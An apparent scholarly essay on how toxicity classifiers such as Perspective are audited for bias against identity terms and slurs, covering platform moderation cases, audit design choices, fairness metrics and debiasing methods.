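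Disagreement within a group about which words are offensive is not a reason to let outsiders decide, because outsiders disagree too. It could be a reason to let each person choose what to see. Chance and colleagues discuss such personal filters, but note that they leave users to manage the abuse themselves. A filter that hides posts containing the N-word would also hide friendly posts that Black users write to each other.

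A group can also object to a word that other people consider an ordinary description. "M\*rzyn" is an old Polish word for a Black person, and some Poles still defend it as neutral. After a far-right alliance used it in a meme about immigration, the Oversight Board took up the case and recommended that Meta add the word to its Polish slur list. Meta replied in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* that it would assess whether it could.

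If the targets' objection is enough to make a word offensive, the same should apply to "cis", short for "cisgender", which describes people who are not transgender. In June 2023, Elon Musk, the owner of Twitter (now X), posted that the platform considers both words slurs. Some people hear "cis" as an insult, while many others use it to describe themselves. "Cis" therefore became a slur on X when Musk declared it one if the platform's operator decides, but if the decision rests on how the group feels, the answer depends on which members one asks, as with "queer".

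### Reasons that do not depend on a vote

Most people who accept the complaint about "m\*rzyn" and reject the one about "cis" would say the reasons behind them differ. Black people in Poland are a small minority whom others have long described in demeaning terms, and Polish has other ways to say that someone is Black. "Cis" has no comparable history, and people mostly use it to distinguish one group from another without calling either normal. It can be an insult in some sentences, but so can "gay" or "Muslim". On these grounds, a classifier should treat "cis" as an identity term, even if Musk or a majority of users would prefer otherwise.

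Someone who argues like this appeals to moral reasons that hold whatever the operator, the raters or the group think. The best argument for such reasons is that people already rely on them when they criticise the other authorities. A person who thinks Meta's 2025 rules are unjust, or that raters with racist beliefs are too lenient, means that those rules or ratings are wrong, not just different from someone else's.

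That claim is hard to make sense of if offensiveness is purely relative to a community. Suppose a word is offensive on a forum exactly when most members consider it so. This definition gives sensible results for friendly swearing. It even allows some criticism, since members may misapply their own norm, as Meta misapplied its definition to "tugeges", or their norms may conflict, as when they promise respect to everyone and then delete posts by gay members.

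But suppose the members of a forum consistently find any mention of being gay offensive, and have never promised anyone respect. By the relative standard, "I am a gay man" is offensive there and the penalty for "gay" is correct. A gay member who protests that the others have no good reason to be offended has misunderstood the standard. If most people around them still regarded "queer" as an insult, the activists who began reclaiming the word in the late 1980s had misunderstood it too, and would have become right only after persuading most of those people.

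Under a purely community-relative standard, we can criticize a community's norm as inconsistent or badly applied, but we can never call a consistent and settled norm wrong. A relativist can answer that other communities may condemn the forum by their own standards, but the forum can condemn them in return, and under relativism neither judgment carries more weight.

That is a serious defect in a standard for hate speech, but a much less serious one in a standard for causing offence. A survey of a forum's members can show whether a post will upset them, but a slur can demean people without offending anyone, as in Jeshion's example of the two homophobic friends. The average reader can therefore judge reasonably well whether a comment will drive readers away, but is a poor judge of whether it demeans somebody.

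The usual objection to moral reasons is that people disagree about them too. A company that says it follows moral truth has still written a policy, and its staff may be as wrong as anyone else. Disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer, just as disagreement about a disease doesn't prove it has no cause. But a moderator can't look the answer up, so a platform that wants to act on moral reasons needs a public way to argue about them.

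The Oversight Board uses international human rights law to judge Meta's speech rules. Under the test it borrows from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a rule that restricts speech has to be clear, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and restrict no more speech than that aim requires. States wrote these standards, so they still reflect people's opinions, but they let the Board criticise a rule even when Meta has applied it exactly as written.

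It did so in 2024 with "shaheed", an Arabic word that Meta translated as "martyr". Meta keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, and removed any post that called one of these people "shaheed" because it presumed the word was praise. It did not allow the usual exceptions for news reports or neutral discussion. By Meta's account, the word probably led to more removals than any other on its platforms.

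The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* accepted that extremists use the word to glorify killers. But Arabic speakers also use it for soldiers, disaster victims and people who die in accidents, and some families give it to their children as a name. Meta had acknowledged that its rule on the word was probably removing a lot of speech that praised nobody. The company had begun to reconsider the rule in 2020, failed to reach agreement internally and referred the question to the Board.

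Meta had made "shaheed" sufficient for removal whenever it referred to someone on the list. The Board recommended that Meta remove such a post only if it breaks another rule or contains a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. Even then, a news report could stay up. The Board argued that the blanket ban was disproportionate because Meta could pursue the same safety aim with its other rules, and because the ban fell mainly on Arabic speakers and on Muslims who use the word in other languages.

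Meta later agreed to end the ban, which the Oversight Board says had censored millions of people. Meta could have refused, because the Board's recommendations about the rules aren't binding, unlike its rulings on individual posts. In May 2026 the Board counted 73 of its recommendations as still in progress.

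## Where do value judgements enter a bias audit?

To find out whether a classifier treats some words worse than it should, an auditor needs a view of how it should treat them. That view might come from raters, a company's policy, the people the words describe or the auditor's own sense of what is offensive. Many auditors don't state it. Ghosh and colleagues are more open than most in their audit of Perspective, because they separate what the model does from what it ought to do, and check the results with people in each country. They still made judgements at almost every step, and some of these affected which associations they identified as biases.

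### Which words to test

Earlier audits mostly began with a list of groups the researchers already had in mind. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to find words they had not thought of. They took 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019, posted in India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and used Perspective's scores to separate toxic tweets from the rest. Many people in these countries tweet in English, but often in varieties that probably differ from the English in Perspective's training data.

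A word had to pass two statistical tests. First, it had to be more common in a country's toxic tweets than in its other tweets, after a correction that stops very rare and very common words from dominating the list. Second, it had to be more common in that country's toxic tweets than in the toxic tweets of all seven countries combined, which removed swear words that people use everywhere. The number of words that passed both tests ranged from 260 for Jamaica to 666 for India.

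The search found words for religions, nationalities and political camps, along with local insults such as "presstitutes", without anyone having to name a group in advance. But the researchers also tried two other combinations of tests and dropped them because the results were "qualitatively worse", a judgement that depended on their idea of what a good list contains.

The design also limits which biases the search can find. A tweet counted as toxic if Perspective scored it as toxic, so an insult that Perspective doesn't score as toxic turns up only if people often use it alongside words that it does. And if Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to tweets containing "gay" in all seven countries, and people there used the word about equally often, the second test would discard it. That is reasonable in a study of differences between countries, but in a general audit it would hide one of the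 best-known biases.

### Which sentences to put them in

To measure how each word affects a toxicity score, Ghosh and colleagues wrote 33 template sentences about a "person" or "people", then replaced those words with nouns and names from their lists. "Person" is therefore the neutral word. Comparing "Muslim" with "person" tests whether naming a religion raises the score, while comparing it with "Christian" tests only whether the two religions are scored equally.

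The choice of sentences probably matters more. Ten of the 33 are harmless, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and Perspective scored each below 0.12. The other 23 express dislike, disgust or contempt, and their scores range from 0.24 for "These people don't make any sense" to 0.89 for "Person sucks".

The researchers expected an inoffensive word to leave every score unchanged. Few people would dispute that for the harmless sentences, but it is questionable for the hostile ones. "A person disgusts me" scored 0.55. If "person" becomes "Muslim", a complaint about an unnamed individual starts to look like contempt for a religious group, and a classifier meant to detect hate speech should raise the score. Joshi and colleagues would call the identity term necessary for the label in that sentence.

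Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" moved the score most in sentences near the middle of the range, and those sentences are all hostile. So some of the evidence for an undesirable association comes from sentences where a higher score is defensible. An auditor could avoid this problem by judging identity terms only on the harmless sentences, counting the rise for "You are a Tamilian!" as bias but not the rise for "A Muslim disgusts me".

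### How many groups to keep

Each word now had 33 scores, one for each sentence. A clustering program grouped words with similar sets of scores, meaning words that had a similar effect on Perspective. A person has to choose the number of groups. Ghosh and colleagues tried three to six and kept four after inspecting the results, because fewer groups merged words with different effects and more groups left some nearly empty.

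| Group | Effect on Perspective's scores | Examples from India |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raises them, most of all in the middle of the range | "muslim", "women", "feminist", "christian", "australian", "jihadi" |
| 1 | Raises nearly every sentence to a very high score | "morons", "bastards", "scum", "prostitutes" |
| 2 | Raises low scores, with less effect on sentences that already score high | "presstitute", "terrorist", "corrupt", "donkey" |
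| 3 | Hardly changes them | "journalist", "child", "wife", "congi" (an insult for supporters of the Congress party) |

The program grouped the words without using any information about whether they are offensive. It put "jihadi" with "christian" because Perspective reacted similarly to both, and "congi" with "child" because Perspective reacted to neither. The four groups therefore don't match the four combinations of what the model does and what it ought to do. Group 3 alone covers two of these combinations, since it contains both ordinary words that Perspective was right to ignore and insults that it missed, which the 33 scores don't distinguish.

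The researchers made these judgements by reading the word lists. They described group 0 as a sign of undesirable biases and group 2 as containing local slurs that Perspective only partly recognised. Both descriptions fit many of the words, but judging a whole group at once treats "jihadi" the same as "australian". In the Philippines, group 0 included both "asians" and "crackheads".

### Whose ratings count

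The researchers then asked 25 people in each country to sort 60 words each into "inoffensive", "sometimes offensive", "highly offensive" and "don't know this word", which gave five ratings for each of 250 words. Jamaica is missing because the researchers could not recruit anyone there.

Ten of each person's 60 words were control words, and the researchers threw out the answers of anyone who got more than three of those ten wrong. Some check like this is necessary because a few people will always answer carelessly, but it means the researchers had decided some of the right answers before asking anybody.

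The ratings mostly matched the groups. In every country with ratings, people rated the words in group 2 less offensive than those in group 1 and more offensive than those in group 3. In India, the ratings of groups 0 and 3 did not differ significantly. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted this, because they thought Perspective was wrong to penalise the words in group 0.

This is weaker support for their verdict than it seems, because Group 3 includes insults that Perspective missed. Equal averages could therefore mean that both groups mix harmless words with offensive ones. Averaging the ratings of a single word can also hide disagreement between raters. If inoffensive, sometimes offensive and highly offensive count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a word gets 0.4 whether three people call it inoffensive and two call it highly offensive, or four call it sometimes offensive and one calls it inoffensive.

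Nigeria was the exception, with raters there finding group 0 more offensive than group 3 and slightly more offensive than group 2. The Nigerian group 0 includes "feminist", "africans", "junkie" and "maggot". The researchers thought these words were only slightly negative, and took the result as a sign that outsiders can misjudge how a community hears a word. They may be right, but "junkie" and "maggot" are insults in much of the English-speaking world, and group 2 in Nigeria contained "nigerians", which presumably lowered its average. The result may therefore reflect how the words were grouped more than Nigerian opinion.

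Suppose, though, that the Nigerian raters did find "feminist" offensive. If local opinion is the standard, Perspective's penalty for the word is correct in Nigeria and the audit should stop counting it as a bias. The penalty could still be a bias under a moral standard, because the ratings only show how unpopular feminism is there.

The researchers also acknowledge that their Indian raters probably overrepresent the middle class, the upper castes and a few states with technology hubs. Such a panel might judge "presstitute" well enough but misjudge a slur for Dalits.

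### Metrics that start from a label

Most audits report bias as a number, and the usual formulas assume that every test sentence already has a correct label. Dixon and colleagues made their test sentences by putting identity terms into templates. They labelled "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" non-toxic and "I hate all [word]" toxic, whichever word went in. A template can keep the same label for every word only if no word on the list makes a harmless sentence toxic, so somebody has to keep slurs off the list before the test begins.

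Here are invented scores for three words in sentences based on theirs:

| Word | "I am a [word] person" (harmless) | "[Word] people are just like everyone else" (harmless) | "I hate all [word] people" (hostile) | "[Word] people are gross" (hostile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| gay | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| queer | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The simplest metric is the false positive equality difference. It compares the false positive rate (FPR) for each word *t* with the rate for the whole test and adds up the gaps:

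false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier flags two of the six harmless sentences, so its overall false positive rate is 0.33. The rate is 0 for "straight", 0 for "gay" and 1 for "queer". The differences from the overall rate add up to 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.67, or 1.33, whereas equal rates would give 0.

The result depends on the threshold. At 0.8, the classifier flags no harmless sentence and the metric falls to 0. Auditors often avoid this dependence by using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

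Calculated only on the "queer" sentences, the AUC is 1, because both hostile sentences score above both harmless ones. That misses the fact that all four scores are high compared with those for the other words. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed the pinned AUC, which mixes the sentences containing the word with an equal number sampled from the whole test:

pinned AUC*ₜ* = AUC(sentences with *t* + equal-sized sample of all sentences)

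If the sample happens to be the four "straight" sentences, there are 16 pairs of a harmless and a hostile sentence. The classifier ranks one pair wrongly, because a harmless sentence about queer people (0.75) scores higher than a hostile one about straight people (0.70), so the pinned AUC is 15/16, or 0.94.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw later found a flaw in pinned AUC, described in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). They deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a test of an early Perspective model. The model's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which made it look less biased even though the model hadn't changed. This model made its mistakes on the harmless sentences, so it scored better when the test contained fewer of them. Real comments are seldom balanced. In a collection of 1.8 million that the same team released,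 raters had labelled 28% of those mentioning gay people toxic, compared with 8% overall.

The replacement, in Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, is a set of separate metrics that don't depend on this balance. Write *D*⁺*ₜ* and *D*⁻*ₜ* for the toxic and harmless sentences that contain the word, and *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ for those that don't:

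- Subgroup AUC = AUC(*D*⁻*ₜ* + *D*⁺*ₜ*). It is low when the classifier can't tell harmless from toxic sentences containing the word.
- BPSN AUC = AUC(*D*⁺ + *D*⁻*ₜ*). It is low when harmless sentences with the word outscore toxic ones without it, which leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC = AUC(*D*⁻ + *D*⁺*ₜ*). It is low when toxic sentences with the word score below harmless ones without it, which leads to missed abuse.
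- Average equality gap = ½ − P(a sentence without the word outscores one with it), calculated separately for harmless and toxic sentences. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A positive value means that the word's sentences tend to score higher than others with the same label.

For the invented scores, these come to:

| Word | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Equality gap, harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
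| straight | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | −0.5 |
| gay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| queer | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.5 |

The one badly ordered pair now appears twice, as a risk of false positives for "queer" and a risk of missed abuse for "straight". This is much more informative than a single number, but it doesn't show which gaps are wrong. Borkan and colleagues note that not every difference in scores is harmful and that a small shift may not matter in some uses. They also call their reliance on accurate labels a significant assumption. If the raters had marked "I am a gay man" as toxic, a classifier that flagged it would be scored as correct.

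### Moving "queer" to the other list

Suppose someone moves "queer" from the list of identity terms to a list of slurs. The classifier and its scores do not change.

If the audit leaves slurs out, only "straight" and "gay" remain. Neither has a false positive at the 0.5 threshold, so the false positive equality difference drops from 1.33 to 0. If the audit keeps slurs in, on the standard that nobody should have to read them, all four "queer" sentences count as toxic. The classifier flagged all four, so the same scores that counted as bias against queer people now count as perfect detection of a slur. A classifier that gave the two harmless "queer" sentences 0.10 and 0.20 would have no false positives under the first list and two missed slurs under the second.

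Taking "queer" out of the test also changes the result for "gay", because each word on the list helps set the standard for the others. With "queer" included, harmless sentences about gay people scored in the middle, and their equality gap was 0. With only "straight" left for comparison, the gap is 0.5, the largest possible.

The choice of word list could also change how we judge real scores. Borkan and colleagues had "queer" on their identity list when they compared Perspective's first model with a version that Jigsaw had trained to be less biased. For harmless sentences, the equality gap for "queer" rose from 0.28 to 0.38, which means that a sentence with the word got a higher toxicity score than one without it about 78% of the time in the first version and 88% in the later one. The rise may partly reflect lower scores for other words. It counts as a step backwards because "queer" is on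 the identity list, but would count as a small improvement if the word were on a slur list.

### Borrowing a standard

Some auditors make their own lists of offensive words. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested 2,671 words from television news programmes. Two of the researchers separately judged which words were offensive, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They set aside 65 words as offensive and treated unusually high scores for the other 2,606 as Perspective's mistakes. Those 2,606 include "queer" and "H\*mie", a slur for Jewish people.

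Their templates only mention each word, as in "Did he say [word]?", and they hold that even an offensive word would not make such a sentence rude. Anyone who thinks that slurs are taboo even in quotations would disagree. The templates did reveal a problem that older ones had missed. Jigsaw had altered Perspective to reduce its penalties for identity terms, but in this test "gay", "Muslim" and "women" each raised the toxicity score of at least one of the five sentences to 0.5 or higher. Van der Wal and colleagues argue that researchers can't observe bias in a language model directly, much as they can't observe intelligence, so they need to check how far they can trust each test of it.

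Hede and colleagues also had to decide how small a deviation to report. They took 742 ordinary words, which had an average score of 0.09 in the templates. They then listed any other inoffensive word whose average was more than two standard deviations above that, or about 0.11. The list has 325 entries, including "you", "she", "baby" and "President".

A deviation that is harmless in moderation can reverse a research finding. No moderator would notice a score of 0.11, but these researchers wanted to know whether political scientists could use Perspective to compare the civility of whole programmes, where small errors can add up. Human raters found *PBS NewsHour* clearly more civil than *The Rachel Maddow Show*, while Perspective gave the PBS excerpts the higher average toxicity (0.17 against 0.15). PBS used more of the listed words, and Perspective missed much of the sarcasm on the other programme.

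An auditor can also take the standard from someone else. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, collected 56 phrases for people with and without disabilities and consulted the guidelines of three American organisations to sort them into recommended and non-recommended ones. They then took 1,000 sentences from Reddit containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each phrase, and recorded how much Perspective's score changed. Recommended phrases raised it by 0.007 on average and non-recommended ones by 0.057. The averages for some topics, with one example of each kind of phrase, were:

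| Topic | Recommended | Change | Non-recommended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome | "a person with Down's syndrome" | 0.02 | "a m\*ngoloid" | 0.14 |
| Hearing | "a deaf person" | 0.03 | "a deaf mute person" | 0.12 |
| Sight | "a blind person" | 0.04 | "a sight deficient person" | 0.03 |
| Chronic illness | "a person who is chronically ill" | 0.03 | "an invalid" | 0.01 |
| No disability | "a person without a disability" | 0.00 | "a normal person" | 0.00 |

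If the guidelines are the standard, Perspective correctly reacted more to the non-recommended phrases overall, but it was wrong on phrases about sight and chronic illness. It also missed "a normal person", which the guidelines reject as a term for someone without a disability.

Published guidelines are a better source than two researchers' private opinions, because readers can look them up and object to them. But they are advice on how to write, and advising against a phrase does not show that it is toxic. The non-recommended list puts "a differently abled person" and "a disabled person" alongside "a r\*tarded person". A style guide can sensibly discourage all three, but a forum that scored them all as toxic would penalise the many people who call themselves disabled. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the two-way split is coarse and follows American norms, and they want disabled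 people to have more say before anyone tries a finer one.

Reporting an average is a choice too. Recommended phrases raised scores by only 0.007 on average, but "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62, compared with 0.08 for "I am a person". The phrase may hardly affect the score of a long comment about something else, while someone who uses it to introduce themselves in a support group gets the full increase.

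### Saying who is harmed

Each of these numbers should come with a reason for thinking that the deviation is bad. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and often found no such reason. About a third of the papers showed no apparent moral concern, and many of those discussed only how well the system performed. Others named a harm but measured something else. A fifth of the papers mentioned unfair access to resources or opportunities as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state why a behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom, even if the answer seems obvious.

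Stating whom a penalty harms, and how, would help an auditor separate the words that the clustering program put together in India. A penalty for "muslim" can remove posts in which Muslims talk about their own lives, and discourage them from writing more. It is hard to name anyone who suffers much from a penalty for "australian". A penalty for "jihadi" may hinder reporting on terrorism, but it may also protect Muslims whose neighbours call them that. An auditor who wrote these reasons down could still be wrong, but a critic would know what to dispute.

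Dixon and colleagues argued that the harm also depends on how a site uses the score. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that if a site deletes posts about deafness, other people lose the chance to read them. They also consider sites that ask writers to reconsider a comment before posting it. These sites don't delete the comment, but their message tells a deaf person that an ordinary self-description may be offensive.

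Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, tried to work out which harms existing tests measure. They matched Dixon and colleagues' test to disparagement (treating a group as less worthy of respect) and erasure (failing to represent it adequately). They matched Hutchinson and colleagues' test to both of these harms, as well as stereotyping and dehumanisation. They add that others could reasonably match the tests differently, and ask test designers to document the purpose and limits of their tests.

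An association in a model may do no harm if the model doesn't act on it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight language models to estimate the social status of people with various Chilean surnames. The models also scored applicants with identical records but different surnames for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Seven of the eight clearly linked elite surnames with higher status than common ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest link, a gap of 62 points out of 100, yet elite surnames had practically no effect on its decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest links, but it was the only model that detectably favoured applicants with elite surnames, and the effect was small.

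Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated at only 0.20 with the effect on decisions. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. It also tested surnames, not toxicity. A toxicity score is closer to a decision than a guess about status is, because a site compares the score directly with a threshold. In a language model that reads a policy and then decides, associations and decisions could differ widely. Such a model might link "Muslim" with abuse when asked about the word and still leave up harmless posts by Muslims, so an auditor who cares about removed posts should test which posts the model removes.

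### A tool that changes during the audit

Even a well-argued verdict applies only to the model the auditor tested, and Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that the rescoring which roughly halved the number of toxic test sentences also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. An auditor who found a smaller penalty for "gay" in the second year of a project could not tell from the scores whether Jigsaw had fixed that penalty or changed something else.

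Jigsaw also published too little about its raters for outsiders to trace a bias to its cause. If Perspective penalises a dialect, the reason could be who the raters were, what instructions they had or which comments they saw. Hartmann and colleagues describe such disparities as "measurable but not explicable". The cause matters for judging the penalty as well as for fixing it, because a penalty that comes from raters who disliked a group is easier to condemn than one that comes from raters who correctly applied a strict rule about swearing.

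Some researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained new classifiers on those labels and then used Perspective to grade the results. This could also hide Perspective's mistakes, because a new classifier that had copied its penalty for an identity term would agree with it and get a good grade. To find the error, researchers have to compare the scores with judgements from another source, such as the local ratings that Ghosh and colleagues collected.

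Before Perspective's shutdown on 31 December, Hartmann and colleagues saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with those scores and look for words that are frequent in high-scoring texts. They won't be able to replace a word in one of the texts and get a new score, which is how an auditor finds out whether the word itself affected the score.

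The same paper calls for a successor with numbered versions, public information about its raters, and auditors who are independent of the people maintaining it. It also recommends that the affected communities help define toxicity, and that their disagreements be shown rather than averaged. Existing replacements do not meet these requirements. OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Models that follow a written policy let the auditor read the standard, but Hartmann and colleagues find that people track versions of these policies no more carefully than they tracked versions of models. An audit of such a system has to record the exact policy as well as the model, since a new sentence about reclaimed slurs could change both how the model scores "queer" and how it should score it.

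## Can the unwanted associations be removed and the wanted ones kept?

When an audit finds that a classifier penalises both "gay" and a slur, its developers will usually want to remove the penalty on "gay" and keep the one on the slur. The classifier learned both penalties from the same comments in the same way, so developers need another way to tell them apart, and most researchers have used a list of words.

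### Adding harmless examples

The first widely known repair worked fairly well. Dixon and colleagues had traced the penalty for "gay" to a shortage of harmless comments containing the word, so they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst affected identity terms. They assumed the articles were harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of the texts containing it down to the average for the whole collection. Based on the published frequencies, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200.

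They compared the repaired model with the original and with a control trained on 4,620 random Wikipedia passages to test whether extra text alone would have helped.

| | Original | Random passages added | Identity-term passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, identity-term templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
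| Equality difference, missed toxic sentences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The repair made the model better on the templates and hardly worse elsewhere, but most of the unevenness between words remained. The equality differences are too large for a single model tested on 51 words, so they are presumably sums over all ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a word's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

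Slurs kept their penalty because nobody added harmless passages containing them. Wikipedia also has articles about slurs, and adding passages from those would presumably have weakened the penalty for slurs too. The repair provides no way to tell identity terms from slurs, so people had to make that distinction by hand when they listed the identity terms.

### Taking the words away

Ghosh and colleagues tried three simple repairs on 120 suspect words that their automatic search had found. They could not retrain Perspective, so they trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on comments released by Jigsaw. In the first repair, they deleted every training comment that contained one of the words. In the second, they masked the words with a placeholder, much like Garg and colleagues' blindness. In the third, they trained the model a little further on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments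 for each word.

The table shows the F1 score for toxicity and the BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless comments containing a word get higher toxicity scores than toxic comments without it. Group 0 is the cluster with words such as "muslim" and "feminist", and group 1 is the cluster of openly offensive words.

| Repair | F1 | BPSN AUC, all 120 words | BPSN AUC, group 0 | BPSN AUC, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
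| None | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Deleting comments | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Masking words | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Rebalancing | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Deletion and masking made the classifier worse at finding toxic comments and slightly worse on the identity terms they were supposed to help. Nearly all the improvement was on openly offensive words. This has some value, since people do write harmless comments containing "scum", but these are the words for which a penalty is most often right. Rebalancing did little harm but barely improved results on identity terms.

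DistilBERT still scored comments with "muslim" too high even though its training comments never contained the word. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that it had picked up the association earlier, from the ordinary text its makers first trained it on. That may be right, but the test used real comments, and a comment about Muslims often contains related words that could raise the score on their own. Swapping single words in fixed sentences, as the researchers did with Perspective, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

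### Teaching the model to rely on something else

Zhou and colleagues left the words in place and tried to make them less useful to the model. They trained a simple classifier whose only input was how often the listed words occurred in a tweet. They then trained RoBERTa together with it, so that learning what the simple classifier already predicted did little to reduce the training error. Afterwards they discarded the simple classifier. One version covered only swear words, and the other all three of their word classes.

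They also tried a method that uses no word list and trains the model on only the third of the tweets that had been hardest for it.

| Training | Accuracy | False positives, identity terms | False positives, slurs and similar | False positives, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% |
| Discounting swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| Discounting all three classes | 90.4% | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% |
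| Hardest third only | 94.5% | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% |

The large drop for slurs comes to only two tweets, because the test had just 14 inoffensive tweets with slurs. The drop for swearing is real. Discounting swear words prevented about 43 friendly tweets from being wrongly flagged, but judging by the F1 scores, the number of toxic tweets with swear words that the model missed rose from about 30 to nearly 600. Given how many labelling errors Zhou and colleagues found, some of the missed tweets labelled toxic were probably friendly too, but it is hard to believe that most were.

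Training on the hardest third comes closest to what most developers want, with fewer false positives on identity terms and almost the same treatment of slurs and swearing. This doesn't show that the hard tweets taught the model to distinguish identity terms from offensive words, because training on the easiest third cut false positives on identity terms slightly further, to 5.9%, even though those terms were more strongly correlated with toxicity there than in the full data. Weakening a correlation in the data is evidently not a dependable way to weaken the association in the model.

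For dialect, changing the labels worked better than changing the training. Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If raters had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect, and agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

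A model trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. The rate was 16.1% when training discounted the dialect, and 13.7% when it used only the hardest third of the examples. Relabelling also narrowed the gap between the flag rates for Black and white users from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7, while training on the hardest third hardly changed it.

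The new labels depend on a judgement about words as well as dialect. GPT-3 turned "That n\*gga needs anger management" into "That guy needs anger management", and the tweet was relabelled non-toxic. Accepting this change means accepting that the word can mean much the same as "guy". Many Black speakers would agree, but neither GPT-3 nor the classifier used information about who had written the tweet. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method on a real site, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English.

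### Repairs that need a list

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found a more precise way to use a word list. They worked mainly with posts from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. From the words that a simple classifier relied on most, they picked 25 group names and related terms, including "muslim", "women" and "white" but no slurs.

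To measure a word's importance, φ(*w*), they compared BERT's hate score with and without the word, averaged over many versions of the surrounding text. They then trained BERT with an extra penalty:

loss = *J* + α × Σ φ(*w*)²

*J* is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the listed words in a post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to a word's average effect across different contexts, so the classifier can still use "women" in combination with "I hate". This is close to the rule that an identity term may contribute to the verdict but should not determine it.

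The test for false positives used 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the listed words and were assumed to contain no hate speech outside quotations.

| Method | F1 on Gab posts | News articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Listed words removed | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Mild penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7% | 90.1% |

With the strong penalty, the model flagged as few news articles as it did with the words removed, and it lost far less accuracy on Gab. In a ranking of words by importance under the mild penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places and "jews" 773, while the N-word stayed at the top. So a penalty can weaken unwanted associations in a model while keeping wanted ones.

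The separation was imperfect. "N\*gga" fell 269 places and a slur for Jewish people fell 90, although neither was on the list. Before the repair, the 20 most important words also included "nitrous" and "nihon", a Japanese name for Japan. BERT breaks rare words into pieces, and these two probably shared a piece with the N-word.

A list also has to be complete. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, 2022) applied Kennedy and colleagues' method to misogynist tweets and then removed "women" and "woman" from the list. F1 on the tweets fell from 60.5% to 43.7%. On template sentences, the average subgroup AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 of a BERT model with no repair.

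### A repair without a list

Attanasio and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on knowing the affected words in advance. BERT represents each word partly by mixing in information from the other words in the sentence, and its attention weights determine how much each one contributes. If word *i* gives weight *aᵢⱼ* to word *j*, the entropy of its attention is

*Hᵢ* = −Σ *aᵢⱼ* log *aᵢⱼ*

A word that puts all its weight on itself has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its weight evenly over ten words has an entropy of about 2.3. During training, the method rewards high average entropy across the words in a sentence, which pushes the model to use a wider context for every word.

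On the misogyny tweets, this raised the average subgroup AUC from 0.71 to 0.80 and kept F1 at about 70%. The repaired model correctly did not flag "I'm just a sk\*nk for understanding the basics of life!", which both ordinary BERT and Kennedy and colleagues' method had flagged.

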